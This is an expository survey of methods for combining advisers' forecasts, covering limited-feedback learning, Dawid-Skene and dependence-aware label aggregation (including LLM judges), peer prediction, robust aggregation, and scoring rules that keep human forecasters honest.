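Suppose two advisers have error rates of 49.75% and 50.25%, and the less accurate one is wrong whenever the other is. If an aggregator receives each adviser's answers to half of 10,000 questions, the estimated difference in their error rates has a standard error of 1 percentage point. The true difference is only 0.5 points, so the aggregator will rank them in the wrong order about 31% of the time. If it receives both advisers' answers to every question, they will disagree about 50 times, and the less accurate adviser will be wrong each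 time.

Averaging the two advisers doesn't help the first aggregator, because they err together. Their average has a squared loss of about 0.499, slightly higher than the better adviser's 0.4975. If they erred independently, the average would have a loss of about 0.375, far lower than that of either adviser alone. Each adviser's individual record would look the same in both cases.

The final forecast also has to use two advisers. Suppose one always says 0, the other always says 1, and the event happens slightly more or less than half the time. Even an aggregator that receives both forecasts on every question needs a long record to identify the better adviser. If it must follow one of them, its excess error can again shrink no faster than about 1/√T. Averaging the two gives a forecast of 50%, which beats both advisers and requires no record.

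### Eliminate, then average

Saad and Blanchard's rule is simplest when the aggregator hears everyone during training.

1. Compute each adviser's average loss and, for each pair, the typical (root mean squared) difference d between their forecasts.
2. Eliminate an adviser if another's average loss is lower by more than 6α × max(Ld, Bα). Here α is √(ln(4N/δ)/T), δ sets the risk of a mistake, L limits how steeply the loss can change, and B limits its range.
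3. Pick any survivor.
4. Find the survivor whose forecasts differ most from the first one's.
5. Average the two equally.

Disagreement between surviving advisers is useful because averaging helps more when their forecasts differ widely. By the crowd-error identity, the squared loss of two advisers' average forecast is d²/4 lower than their mean squared loss, where d is the difference between their forecasts. If the forecasts are similar, averaging gains little, but neither adviser can be much worse than the other without failing the test.

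The arithmetic is short if one of the pair is the best adviser. The other survived, so its expected loss is higher by at most some constant c times d/√T, leaving aside the test's minimum margin. The average's excess error is then at most

cd/(2√T) − d²/4

This is largest when d = c/√T, where it equals c²/(4T), so the excess error is of order 1/T whatever the value of d. Step 4 still helps if neither the first choice nor the second is the best adviser. The best adviser has very probably survived, and it can't be further from the first choice than the second choice is, so a similar argument works with a larger constant.

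Exponential weights with full feedback also reach the 1/T rate for squared loss, but only on average over possible training records. There is a fixed probability of drawing a record on which the excess error can still be of order 1/√T. Records on which the mixture beats the best adviser offset this in the average. The elimination rule's guarantee holds with high probability for the single record the aggregator has.

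When the aggregator can consult only two advisers per question, it chooses the pair of surviving advisers it has consulted together least often. At the end, it averages two survivors if it has consulted them together often enough, and otherwise follows the survivor with the lowest average loss. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the excess error is at most the smaller of N²/T and √(N/T).

The N² comes from the number of pairs of advisers and is a serious drawback for a large panel. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the fast rate gives the smaller bound only when T exceeds N³, which is 1,000 questions for ten advisers and a million for a hundred. Hearing M advisers together reduces N² to (N/M)², because each question then covers every pair among them, and twenty advisers form 190 pairs.

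The formula for eliminating advisers also has large constants. With ten advisers, squared loss, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 questions on which the aggregator hears from every adviser, it never eliminates an adviser whose Brier score is within 0.06 of the best. Real forecasters often differ by less than that, so a practical version would need a tighter test.

### Why similar advisers are easier to rank

When two advisers answer the same question, their squared losses differ by at most twice the difference between their forecasts, so if the forecasts are close, most of the luck cancels when their losses are compared.

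Suppose one adviser's expected Brier score is 0.01 better than another's. If both answer the same questions and their forecasts typically differ by 0.20, the aggregator needs at most 6,400 questions for this gap to be twice its standard error. If their forecasts typically differ by 0.05, it needs at most 400. If they instead answer different questions, and each adviser's Brier score on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, it needs 3,200 questions from each, however similar the advisers are.

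In Saad and Blanchard's analysis, the number of shared questions needed to eliminate an adviser is proportional to the larger of L²d²/g² and B/g, where g is the gap in expected loss. When advisers are heard one at a time, the standard number is proportional to B²/g², which is never smaller and can be much larger for a close rival.

Dropping advisers along the way is useful when the aggregator has a fixed total budget instead of a limit per question. The aggregator consults all the remaining advisers on each question and drops one as soon as another is clearly better. With N advisers, it needs at most about N/ε consultations to reach an excess error of ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Blanchard points out that this is at worst a logarithmic factor more than with full feedback, and can be far less if many advisers are poor.

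### Beyond independent questions

Saad and Blanchard (2023), in *Constant regret for sequence prediction with limited advice*, dropped the assumption that questions are independent. For squared loss and similar losses, an aggregator that combines two of N advisers on each question and sees the losses of M advisers, with M at least three, has total regret of order (N/M) ln N, which doesn't grow with the number of questions T. If it combines two advisers and sees only two losses, their bound is of order N² ln N. If it sees only one loss per question, its worst-case regret is at least of order √(NT).

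In the method Blanchard describes, the aggregator draws two advisers by weight and publishes the midpoint of their forecasts. It then gives each other adviser it scores a penalty based on the difference between that adviser's loss and the loss of one of the two drawn. When advisers perform alike, these differences are small, and so is the noise in the penalties.

A second observation also helps in some other problems. In *Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice* (2018), the aggregator takes one action and also sees the loss of one other. Saad and Blanchard note that the regret still grows like √T but can shrink when all the actions have similar losses, which is impossible with bandit feedback alone.

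### Buying votes only when they matter

These methods fix the number of advisers per question or the total budget. Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin (2012), in *Wisely Using a Budget for Crowdsourcing*, present CrowdSense, an algorithm that instead buys more votes on close questions. Their example is a shoe company that wants to know whether most of its product testers would like a new sneaker, without sending it to all of them.

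1. Estimate each voter's quality as (a + k)/(c + 2k), where c is the number of votes cast so far, a is how many agreed with the weighted majority of those asked, and k is a constant that pulls short records towards one half.
2. Ask the two voters with the highest quality and one other at random.
3. Add up the qualities on each side and take the difference.
4. Subtract the quality of the best voter not yet asked, as if that person would vote with the losing side, and divide by the number of voters including that person.
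5. If the result is below a threshold, buy that vote and return to step 3. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the first three voters have qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the next has 0.75, and the threshold is 0.1. If all three say yes, the result is (2.3 − 0.75)/4 = 0.39, and the algorithm stops. If only the second says no, the result is (0.7 − 0.75)/4 = −0.01, and the algorithm buys a fourth vote.

Ertekin and colleagues tested CrowdSense on film ratings, searches for related chemical patents, and two sets of predictions made mostly by machine-learning models. In the film data, each of the 11 voters agreed with the full crowd's majority between 47% and 96% of the time, so there was much to gain from choosing voters well. The researchers report that a subset of voters can reliably reproduce the crowd's verdict. Two versions of CrowdSense with explicit probability models were no more accurate than the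 original.

The target was the crowd's opinion, which is useful to a shoe company, but the results don't show whether the method finds the truth. The quality score also favours voters who agree with those it already rates highest. In the example, if the top two voters agree and the randomly chosen third dissents, the dissenter gets credit only if the algorithm buys more votes and these overturn the majority. A voter who agrees with the crowd half the time keeps a weight of about 0.5, whereas the log-odds formula would give zero.

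### Advisers who learn

Some advisers improve with practice, and the aggregator may have to decide which ones get to practice. A company might score twenty recommendation models on every request but have the computing power to retrain only two. A model with a poor record may be bad, or it may just need more training.

*Learning to Use Learners' Advice* (2017) shows how hard it can be to choose which advisers to ask by constructing sequences of losses on which no aggregator can shrink its average regret to zero, however long it runs. On one of these sequences, an aggregator that handles the early rounds well enough for the other sequences has an average regret of at least 0.038.

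In *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints*, Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by assuming that outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the aggregator knows how fast each adviser learns. Their algorithm, M-LCB, gives each adviser two scores after n updates.

- The optimistic score is the average loss during training minus U(n)/n, where U(n) is the most regret the adviser should have accumulated by then. It estimates how good the adviser could become.
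- The pessimistic score is the average loss plus a margin that shrinks like 1/√n. It limits how bad the adviser's advice is likely to be now.

The aggregator trains the M advisers with the lowest optimistic scores and follows whichever of them has the lowest pessimistic score. Suppose one adviser has an average loss of 0.20 after 1,000 updates and another has 0.30 after 50. If U(n) = √n, their optimistic scores are 0.17 and 0.16, so the second has priority for training. The first still has the lower pessimistic score, so the aggregator follows it if it trains both. The aggregator uses an average or a random draw of the chosen adviser's past decisions, instead of the latest one, to smooth out erratic learning.

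If each adviser's own regret grows like n^α, the total regret is of order

√(NT/M) + (N/M)^(1−α) × T^α

apart from logarithms, and Latypov and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case. For many standard learning methods α is one half, and both terms are then √(NT/M). Training few advisers therefore multiplies the regret by √(N/M), just as asking few does.

In a test on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, with seven models and two updates per round, M-LCB had a total loss of 6,604, the lowest of the methods compared, while the best single model had 6,589. In a simulation with ten advisers, some of the weaker ones learned fastest, so they looked good early on. Both M-LCB and the earlier limited-advice algorithm improved as the training budget grew. Latypov and colleagues tuned M-LCB's margins in a separate simulation but ran the limited-advice algorithm with the settings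 from its theory, which are usually cautious, so part of any difference between the two may come from that tuning.

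## Weighting advisers when no answers are available

Some questions take years to resolve, and others never do. A forecasting website in its first week has no outcomes to learn from, and someone combining grades for ten thousand essays will never learn the essays' true quality. In such cases the aggregator has only the advisers' answers, and must work out who is accurate from how those answers relate to one another.

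### What agreement reveals about accuracy

If errors are independent, agreement between advisers is good evidence of accuracy. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and an adviser is right with probability p whichever is true. Let s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. A formula in Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, then reduces to

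correlation between the votes of advisers i and j = sᵢ × sⱼ

Three advisers are enough to solve for every s, because s₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃. If the three correlations are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, then s₁² is 0.64, so the first adviser is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% and 60% for the others. Advisers who were right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would produce the same correlations, so the aggregator also has to assume that most advisers beat chance.

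### The Dawid-Skene method

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. It estimates the answers and the advisers' error rates together in a loop, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes in full.

1. Guess the answers. A common start is to use the share of advisers who voted yes as the probability of yes.
2. Estimate each adviser's error rates as if those probabilities were correct. The chance that Ana votes yes when the answer is yes is the sum of the probabilities of yes on the questions where she voted yes, divided by the sum on all her questions.
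3. Re-estimate the answers with Bayes' rule, using the new error rates. This is a vote with log-odds weights, with separate weights for a yes and a no.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2026) describes the result as a way to approximate the best weighted vote without the true answers. It can work well if advisers err independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve advisers with independent errors, five good, five mediocre and two mostly worse than chance. With three to seven votes on each of 1,500 questions, Dawid-Skene was right six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote.

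### How clones take over

Now suppose that three of five advisers are clones who are right 60% of the time. The other two, Iris and Jack, are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent of everyone else's. On a long record, the loop produces these estimates of accuracy:

| | Each clone | Iris and Jack |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| First estimate | 82% | 67% |
| Second estimate | 98% | 57% |
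| Third estimate | 100% | 56% |

The clones start with three fifths of the votes on every question, so the first guesses lean towards their answers. That makes the clones look accurate, which raises their weights and moves the next guesses closer to their answers. Eventually the aggregator always gives the clones' answer and is right 60% of the time. A majority vote would do no better, but the aggregator also wrongly estimates that the clones are 100% accurate. An aggregator who knew the true accuracies and counted the clones as one adviser would be right 83% of the time.

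Adding questions makes the problem worse. Three independent advisers who are each right 60% of the time would almost never agree on every question, so when clones do, a model that assumes independence fits their votes much better by treating them as perfect. Each further question multiplies the evidence for treating them as perfect by about 3.5.

If the aggregator knows which advisers are clones, it can merge them into one, and its estimates will be correct. Shared error that nobody knows about is harder to handle. Suppose three advisers each repeat some hidden answer 80% of the time, with independent slips. They are each right 80% of the time if the hidden answer is the truth, but only 56% of the time if it is the view of a newsletter that is right 60% of the time. Every pattern of votes is equally likely in both cases, so the aggregator cannot tell them apart without an assumption from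 outside the votes, however many unanswered questions it sees.

### Methods that model dependence

Jaffe and colleagues assume that advisers fall into groups, each with its own hidden source, and that the sources err independently. For four advisers from four different groups, r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₄ × r₂₃, because both products are s₁s₂s₃s₄. If advisers 1 and 2 share a source, r₁₂ is too high and the two products differ. Jaffe and colleagues add up these differences to find the groups, then run an independence-based method within each group and again across the groups.

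They tested it on three data sets from a competition to detect cancer mutations in DNA, with about a hundred programs as advisers. The table shows the average of the error rates on true and false mutations.

| Data set | Majority vote | Assuming independence | Modelling groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

A rule given every program's true accuracy, but which treated their errors as independent, did no better than the method in the middle column, so the remaining error came from ignoring overlap, not from misjudging accuracy. The grouping model is still used, for example in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026).

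Language models that grade text share training data and habits in ways that rarely form neat groups. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) therefore gives each pair of advisers its own tendency to vote alike or differently. In its constructed example, advisers 1 and 3 usually agree, and adviser 2 usually differs from both. On one item, adviser 1 votes no and the other two vote yes. A rule that uses each adviser's correct error rate but treats the advisers as independent gives yes a probability of 96.8%, while the true probability is 3.8%.

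With six language models as advisers, modelling the dependence between pairs raised accuracy over a weighted vote that assumed independence, from 82% to 90% on judging relevance, from 72% to 79% on toxicity and from 61% to 68% on summaries. This extra detail requires a large enough panel. With three advisers, the fullest model has 13 unknowns, but the frequencies of the eight possible vote patterns give only seven independent numbers. With six advisers, there are 43 unknowns and 63 independent numbers.

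In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for hidden influences that all the advisers share, such as a preference for long answers. For numerical scores, the method has four steps.

1. Compute the inverse of the covariance matrix of the advisers' scores.
2. Split it into a part with few non-zero entries, for direct links between particular advisers, and a part that a few hidden factors can explain.
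3. Treat the strongest hidden factor as true quality and the others as shared bias.
4. Weight each adviser by how strongly their scores follow the quality factor.

CARE had the lowest average error on each of six data sets of scores from panels of 11 to 20 language models. The largest reduction that Zhao and colleagues report is 26.8%, relative to a majority vote, but on the same data CARE's error was only 9% below that of the plain average. CARE's error was 3% to 25% lower than that of the best of the four other methods on each data set.

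Step 3 depends on the outside assumption that quality is the strongest factor behind the scores. If a liking for length moved the scores more than quality did, CARE would give more weight to the most biased advisers. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of items that people have rated. On yes-or-no and preference data, one of their two versions had the highest accuracy on five of six data sets. Dawid-Skene fell well below a majority vote on two of them. But on one data set, one version of CARE was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, the lowest of all the methods, and an aggregator without answers has no sure way to pick the better version.

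*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) addresses short records instead. For ratings on a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene estimates 20 numbers per adviser. AGORA uses the order of the scale to reduce this to five, and Ahn proves that Dawid-Skene needs several times as many items to be equally accurate, even when both models are correct. AGORA still assumes that advisers are independent given an item's quality, so it would also give clones too much weight.

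### Peer-prediction scores

Peer prediction began as a way to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. It scores each person's answers against the answers of others. Wang, Liu and Chen (2021) use five such scores to choose forecasters in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*.

One of them, the surrogate scoring rule, draws a random vote from the other advisers' forecasts and uses it in place of the outcome, with a correction for how often such votes are wrong. Suppose they are wrong 30% of the time and Ana says 80%. Her corrected loss is (0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64)/0.4 = −0.41 if the vote is yes and 1.09 if it is no. If the true answer is yes, the vote is yes 70% of the time, so her average corrected loss is 0.04, the same as her loss under the real outcome. The method has to estimate the votes' error rate from the pattern of forecasts across many questions.

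Another score, correlated agreement, rewards agreement beyond chance. Two people who each say yes to 90% of questions at random agree 82% of the time but score zero.

All five scores assume that the questions are alike and that advisers' evidence is independent given the answer. Clones can therefore exploit the scores. When correlated agreement is used to compare each of the five advisers in the earlier example with every other, the clones average 0.56, and Iris and Jack only 0.18.

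Wang, Liu and Chen tested the scores on 14 sets of human forecasts, seven from geopolitical forecasting tournaments and seven from experiments at MIT. Each set had 50 to 122 questions and 20 to 3,086 forecasters. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the people with the highest peer scores, taking a tenth of the whole group or ten people, whichever was more.

The plain average of everyone scored 0.145 across the 14 sets on a Brier scale from 0 to 1. The selected groups scored between 0.111 and 0.115, depending on which peer score was used, which is 21% to 24% lower. Each of the five methods was significantly better than the plain average on 8 to 10 sets and significantly worse on one. A statistical method related to Dawid-Skene was almost perfect on two sets but worse than always saying 50% on four.

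Selection can also reduce accuracy. On one MIT set, where the majority was right on only 62% of questions, the selected groups scored between 0.261 and 0.268, worse than the plain average's 0.237. Selecting by peer score favors people whose forecasts fit the rest of the group, which helps most when the group is usually right.

### Predictions about other people's answers

An aggregator can also ask each adviser what the others will say. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% answer "yes", but on average they expect 75% to do so. Then "no" is more popular than expected, with 35% of answers instead of 25%. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, therefore picks "no", which is correct. The rule works here because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also know that many others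 will get it wrong.

For numerical forecasts, a related method called minimal pivoting publishes

2 × average forecast − average prediction of what others will say

This helps when advisers share information. Suppose all the advisers know that the usual temperature is 20°C, and each also has a private reading. The readings average 24°C, which is the true value. If each adviser forecasts halfway between 20°C and their own reading, the average forecast is 22°C. They know that the others also give weight to the shared 20°C, so on average they predict that the others will say 21°C. Minimal pivoting gives 2 × 22 − 21 = 23°C, which halves the error. It needs these predictions because the influence of shared knowledge can't be worked out from the forecasts alone.

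The gain in practice is less clear. The seven MIT sets included such predictions, and minimal pivoting beat the plain average on four of them, once by a very small margin. Over all seven, it scored 0.211, slightly worse than the plain average's 0.205. The peer scores, which don't use the extra predictions, did better.

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) adapts the idea to language models by calculating how likely one model's answer is given another's. It proves that the surprisingly popular rule then does worse than a majority vote on average, and that a reversed version, which uses what the models would have predicted if they had given the other answer, does better. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that this result assumes the models' answers are independent given the true answer and requires accurate estimates of how those answers correlate.

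### Planning for the worst case

An aggregator who has only one question can't estimate the advisers' accuracy or how much their errors overlap. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, look for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the aggregator's expected squared loss minus that of someone who has all the evidence and knows how to interpret it. They assume the advisers are honest, share a base rate and apply Bayes' rule correctly. The aggregator sees only their forecasts.

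With two advisers and no restriction on how their evidence is related, no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/4. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the event happens if they land differently. Each adviser sees one coin, so both always say 50%. Someone who saw both coins would be certain and lose nothing. The aggregator can't do better than saying 50% too, which loses 1/4. Always saying 50% never loses more than 1/4, so no rule can guarantee a lower regret than ignoring the advisers does.

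The guarantee improves greatly if one adviser has all of the other's evidence and more, even if the aggregator doesn't know which adviser that is. The plain average then has a worst-case regret of 0.0625, and following the forecast further from 50% has a worst-case regret of at least 0.0714. The lowest possible worst-case regret is (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. The rule that achieves it weights each forecast x by 1/(x(1 − x)), or by the square root of this if the forecasts are more than 0.4 apart. For example, forecasts of 80% and 50% get weights of 0.61 and 0.39 and combine to 68%.

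Arieli and colleagues also found a rule with a regret of 0.0260 for two advisers who are independent given the outcome. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) reports that Guo and colleagues reduced this to 0.0226 in 2025 with a computed rule. Chen, Peng and Tang's own rule, a simple formula that combines log-odds, has a regret just below 0.0226. The lower limit is again about 0.0225, so almost no further improvement is possible. If the evidence bears only on an underlying chance, as air pressure does on the chance of rain, their formula guarantees a regret of at most 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee less than about 0.0234.

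Adding independent advisers doesn't help in the worst case. As their number grows, the best guarantee returns to 1/4, because the aggregator doesn't know the base rate. Suppose ten independent advisers all say 60%. If the base rate is 50%, each has found evidence for the event, and their combined evidence makes the event 98% likely. If the base rate is 80%, each has found evidence against it, and the combined probability is about 0.02%.

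An aggregator who knows neither records nor correlations should therefore try to find out the base rate and whether the advisers have separate evidence. If the base rate is known and the evidence is separate, Bayes' rule gives the exact combination. Chen and colleagues show that the limit of 1/4 remains even if the aggregator knows how often each adviser gives each forecast, as the two coins illustrate. That limit describes the worst case, though, and the plain average scored far better than 0.25 on most of the human data. For large groups that give only yes-or-no recommendations, Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result that following one randomly chosen adviser is the best rule by several worst-case measures.

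Knowing which cases each adviser lumps together can help more. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, give an example with three equally common types of case. One adviser says 30% for types 1 and 2 and 70% for type 3. The other says 10% for type 1 and 60% for types 2 and 3. If both are calibrated, the 30% must be the average of type 1's 10% and type 2's true chance, so type 2's true chance is 50%. The aggregator can therefore get the right forecast for all three types without seeing any outcomes. Tang and Zhang prove that a computer can find such improvements efficiently if the combined forecast may include a random element. Without one, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

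Outcomes, when they arrive, often but not always reveal how the advisers' evidence overlaps. In *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018), two advisers each see one shared clue and one private clue. Each clue is right 75% of the time, and the base rate is 50%. If the shared clue points to yes and both private clues point to no, both advisers say 50%, but the correct forecast is 25%. If all three clues are reversed, both advisers again say 50%, but the correct forecast is 75%. Because the advisers' forecasts are the same in both cases, even an endless record of outcomes would leave the aggregator at 50%.

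## How advisers respond when accuracy earns weight

The methods described so far assume that the weights don't affect the advice. On a forecasting website, advisers may know how the aggregator sets the weights, and a large weight can bring influence, money or a place on a leaderboard. Advisers then have a reason to give the forecasts that earn the most weight, which may not be the ones they believe.

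### Scores that reward honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, an adviser gets the best expected score by reporting an honest belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Squared loss is strictly proper, because an adviser who believes an event has probability b and reports p has an expected loss of

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

and the last term is zero only when p equals b.

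Absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome, is not a proper scoring rule. An adviser who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a loss of 0.42 from saying 70% but only 0.30 from saying 100%.

A small detail in how scores are averaged can also make a proper scoring rule improper. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examined Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question stayed open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it happens, the question closes and those two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, the answer is already clear but the question stays open for the rest of the year, so the first two weeks count for only 2/52 of the score. A forecaster who reports a probability p for those two weeks minimises the expected score, 0.1(1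 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p², by saying 74% instead of 10%.

### Advisers who want weight

In *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, Roughgarden and Schrijvers studied advisers who want the largest expected weight after each outcome. They showed that honesty is always an adviser's best choice exactly when the factor that multiplies the weight is a proper scoring rule. The standard factor, 1 − η × loss, is proper for squared loss but not for absolute loss. Under absolute loss with η = 0.5, an adviser who believes an event is 70% likely expects a factor of 0.79 from reporting 70% and 0.85 from reporting 100%. In 2017 the polling site FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by a form of absolute loss.

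The table shows how large the aggregator's loss might be over a long run, as a multiple of the loss the best adviser would have incurred with honest reports. Both are absolute losses.

| How the aggregator decides | Honest advisers, standard rule | Weight-seeking advisers, standard rule | Weight-seeking advisers, honest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted majority | 2 | 4 | 3.41 |
| Random choice by weight | 1 | 2 | 2.62 |

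The figures for the standard rule double because an adviser who believes an event is 51% likely reports 100%. If the event doesn't happen, the adviser's loss is 1 instead of the 0.51 an honest report would have given. An exaggerated report never has more than about twice the loss of an honest one, so the usual guarantee weakens by at most a factor of two.

Requiring honesty therefore improves the guarantee for a weighted majority and worsens it for a random choice, although the honest rule may do better than its proven bound of 2.62. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also proved that, under absolute loss and mild technical conditions, no rule of this type can bring the average regret to zero when advisers seek weight. These results describe worst cases, and in a simulation with ten advisers, the honest rules lost only about 1.003 times as much as the best adviser after 200,000 questions, while the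 standard rule lost 1.14 times as much.

### Honest updates with low regret

An adviser's influence depends on their share of the total weight, so doubling everyone's weight changes no one's influence. In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) therefore assumed that advisers want a larger share. They found that the standard rule then rewards misreporting, even under squared loss.

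Suppose ten advisers have equal weights, η is 0.5, and nine of them say 0%. Ana believes 50%. If the event happens, the other nine lose half their weight, so each unit of weight Ana keeps is a larger share of the total. She therefore maximizes her expected share by reporting 62%, which loses her less weight than reporting 50% if the event happens and more if it doesn't.

Freeman and colleagues replaced the standard rule with

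new weight = old weight × [1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss)]

The weights sum to one without rescaling, so an adviser's share falls linearly as their own loss rises. Under a proper loss, an adviser therefore gets the largest expected share by reporting honestly. The table shows Ana's share under both rules.

| Rule and report | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Ana's expected share |
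|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 50% | 16.3% | 8.9% | 12.57% |
| Standard, 62% | 17.1% | 8.2% | 12.66% |
| New, 50% | 13.4% | 8.9% | 11.13% |
| New, 62% | 13.9% | 8.3% | 11.06% |

Under the standard rule, Ana exaggerates her forecast by 12 points to gain less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Under the new rule, each adviser in effect bets a fraction η of their weight, and the more accurate advisers win weight from the others. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that a rule that updates shares directly gives advisers an incentive to report truthfully if and only if it is equivalent to a betting scheme of this kind that gives the same incentive and redistributes everything staked among the advisers.

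With N advisers and T questions, the regret is at most 2√(T ln N). For 300 advisers and 5,000 questions, this is 338. Hedge's bounds are 119 in general and 11.4 for squared loss. The guarantee requires a proper loss with a limited range, full feedback, and advisers who care only about their weight on the next question. The impossibility result concerns absolute loss, so it doesn't contradict this guarantee.

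Freeman and colleagues tested the honest rule on forecasts of American football games, with 267 games in each season. Its regret was almost identical to that of the standard rule, and Hedge did better than both. Every method received the same recorded forecasts, so the test measured any performance lost by using the honest rule but not any gained from more honest reports.

Their version of the rule for bandit feedback has regret of order T^(2/3). *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that no choice of settings can improve this rate in the worst case.

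Advisers who care about later questions can sometimes gain by misreporting under the new rule, though the gains were negligible in the examples Freeman and colleagues constructed. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) removes this incentive with a lottery. For each past question, the aggregator picks one adviser at random and gives them a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × their loss on that question. It then follows the adviser with the fewest points, and repeats all the draws before the next question. A lower expected loss on any question improves an adviser's chance of being followed, no matter how many later questions they care about.

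This requires advisers to believe that the questions are independent of one another. The regret is of order √(TN), ignoring a logarithmic factor. For 300 advisers and 5,000 questions, √(TN) is 1,225, which is almost as much as someone would lose by always saying 50%. The guarantee is therefore useful only for small panels or very long runs.

### Prizes for first place

A contest that rewards only the top scorer gives forecasters a reason to take risks, even if its scoring rule is proper. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one event and two forecasters. One believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects the other to report 90%. If the first forecaster honestly reports 80%, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead raises their chance of winning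 to 80%, because they then win if the event happens. The exaggeration worsens their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825, but the prize depends only on who scores best.

Forecasters respond to this incentive. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games said he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

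Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

More questions don't always restore honesty, however. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, show that a forecaster who is far ahead can gain by moving their forecasts towards everyone else's. Suppose the leader knows that each favourite has a 90% chance, while everyone else always says 50% and so loses 0.25 per question. A leader who says 90% stays ahead as long as fewer than 30% of the favourites lose, and saying 70% raises that limit to 40%. Over ten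 questions, the change raises the leader's chance of finishing strictly ahead from 93% to 98.7%. Monroe and colleagues prove that the incentive to hedge persists however many questions there are. They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if both might win and each is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly best only if it chooses the winner partly at random. They propose running a lottery on each question, in which better forecasts get better odds, and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If forecasters treat the questions as independent, honesty is their best strategy, and the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100% as questions are added.

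*WOMAC* (2025) finds that much of the problem comes from luck in the outcomes. If the organisers could score forecasts against the true probabilities and give the prize to the best score, honest reporting would be an equilibrium for a wide range of beliefs. Those probabilities have to be estimated, and *WOMAC* estimates them from the forecasts themselves, so an error that most forecasters share could also distort the scores.

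### Copying and social influence

Weighting by accuracy also gives advisers a reason to copy whoever has the best record. Suppose the leader's errors have a variance of 1, two other advisers' errors have a variance of 2 each, and all three sets of errors are independent. With inverse-variance weights, the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.5. If the two weaker advisers copy the leader, each halves their expected squared error, but the combined forecast's error variance doubles to 1. Copying also prevents them from falling further behind the leader.

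Advisers can also gain by copying the average forecast. Sempere and Lawsen point out that if a site adds up each forecaster's score relative to the others, someone who knows nothing about a question should submit the current average instead of skipping it. By the crowd-error identity, the average never does worse than the forecasters do on average. But people who copy it seldom update their forecasts, so the site's published forecast responds more slowly to news. The aggregator can prevent copying by hiding forecasts until the deadline, although advisers who read the same newsletters may still make similar errors.

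In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested what happens when people see one another's estimates. They split 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve and asked them six questions about geography and crime statistics. Each student answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. Students earned 4, 2 or 1 points for an estimate within 10%, 20% or 40% of the truth, and nothing for agreeing with others or beating them.

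When the students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved much closer together, but the group's error hardly changed. The correct answer was more often near the edge of the range of estimates or outside it, and the students became more confident.

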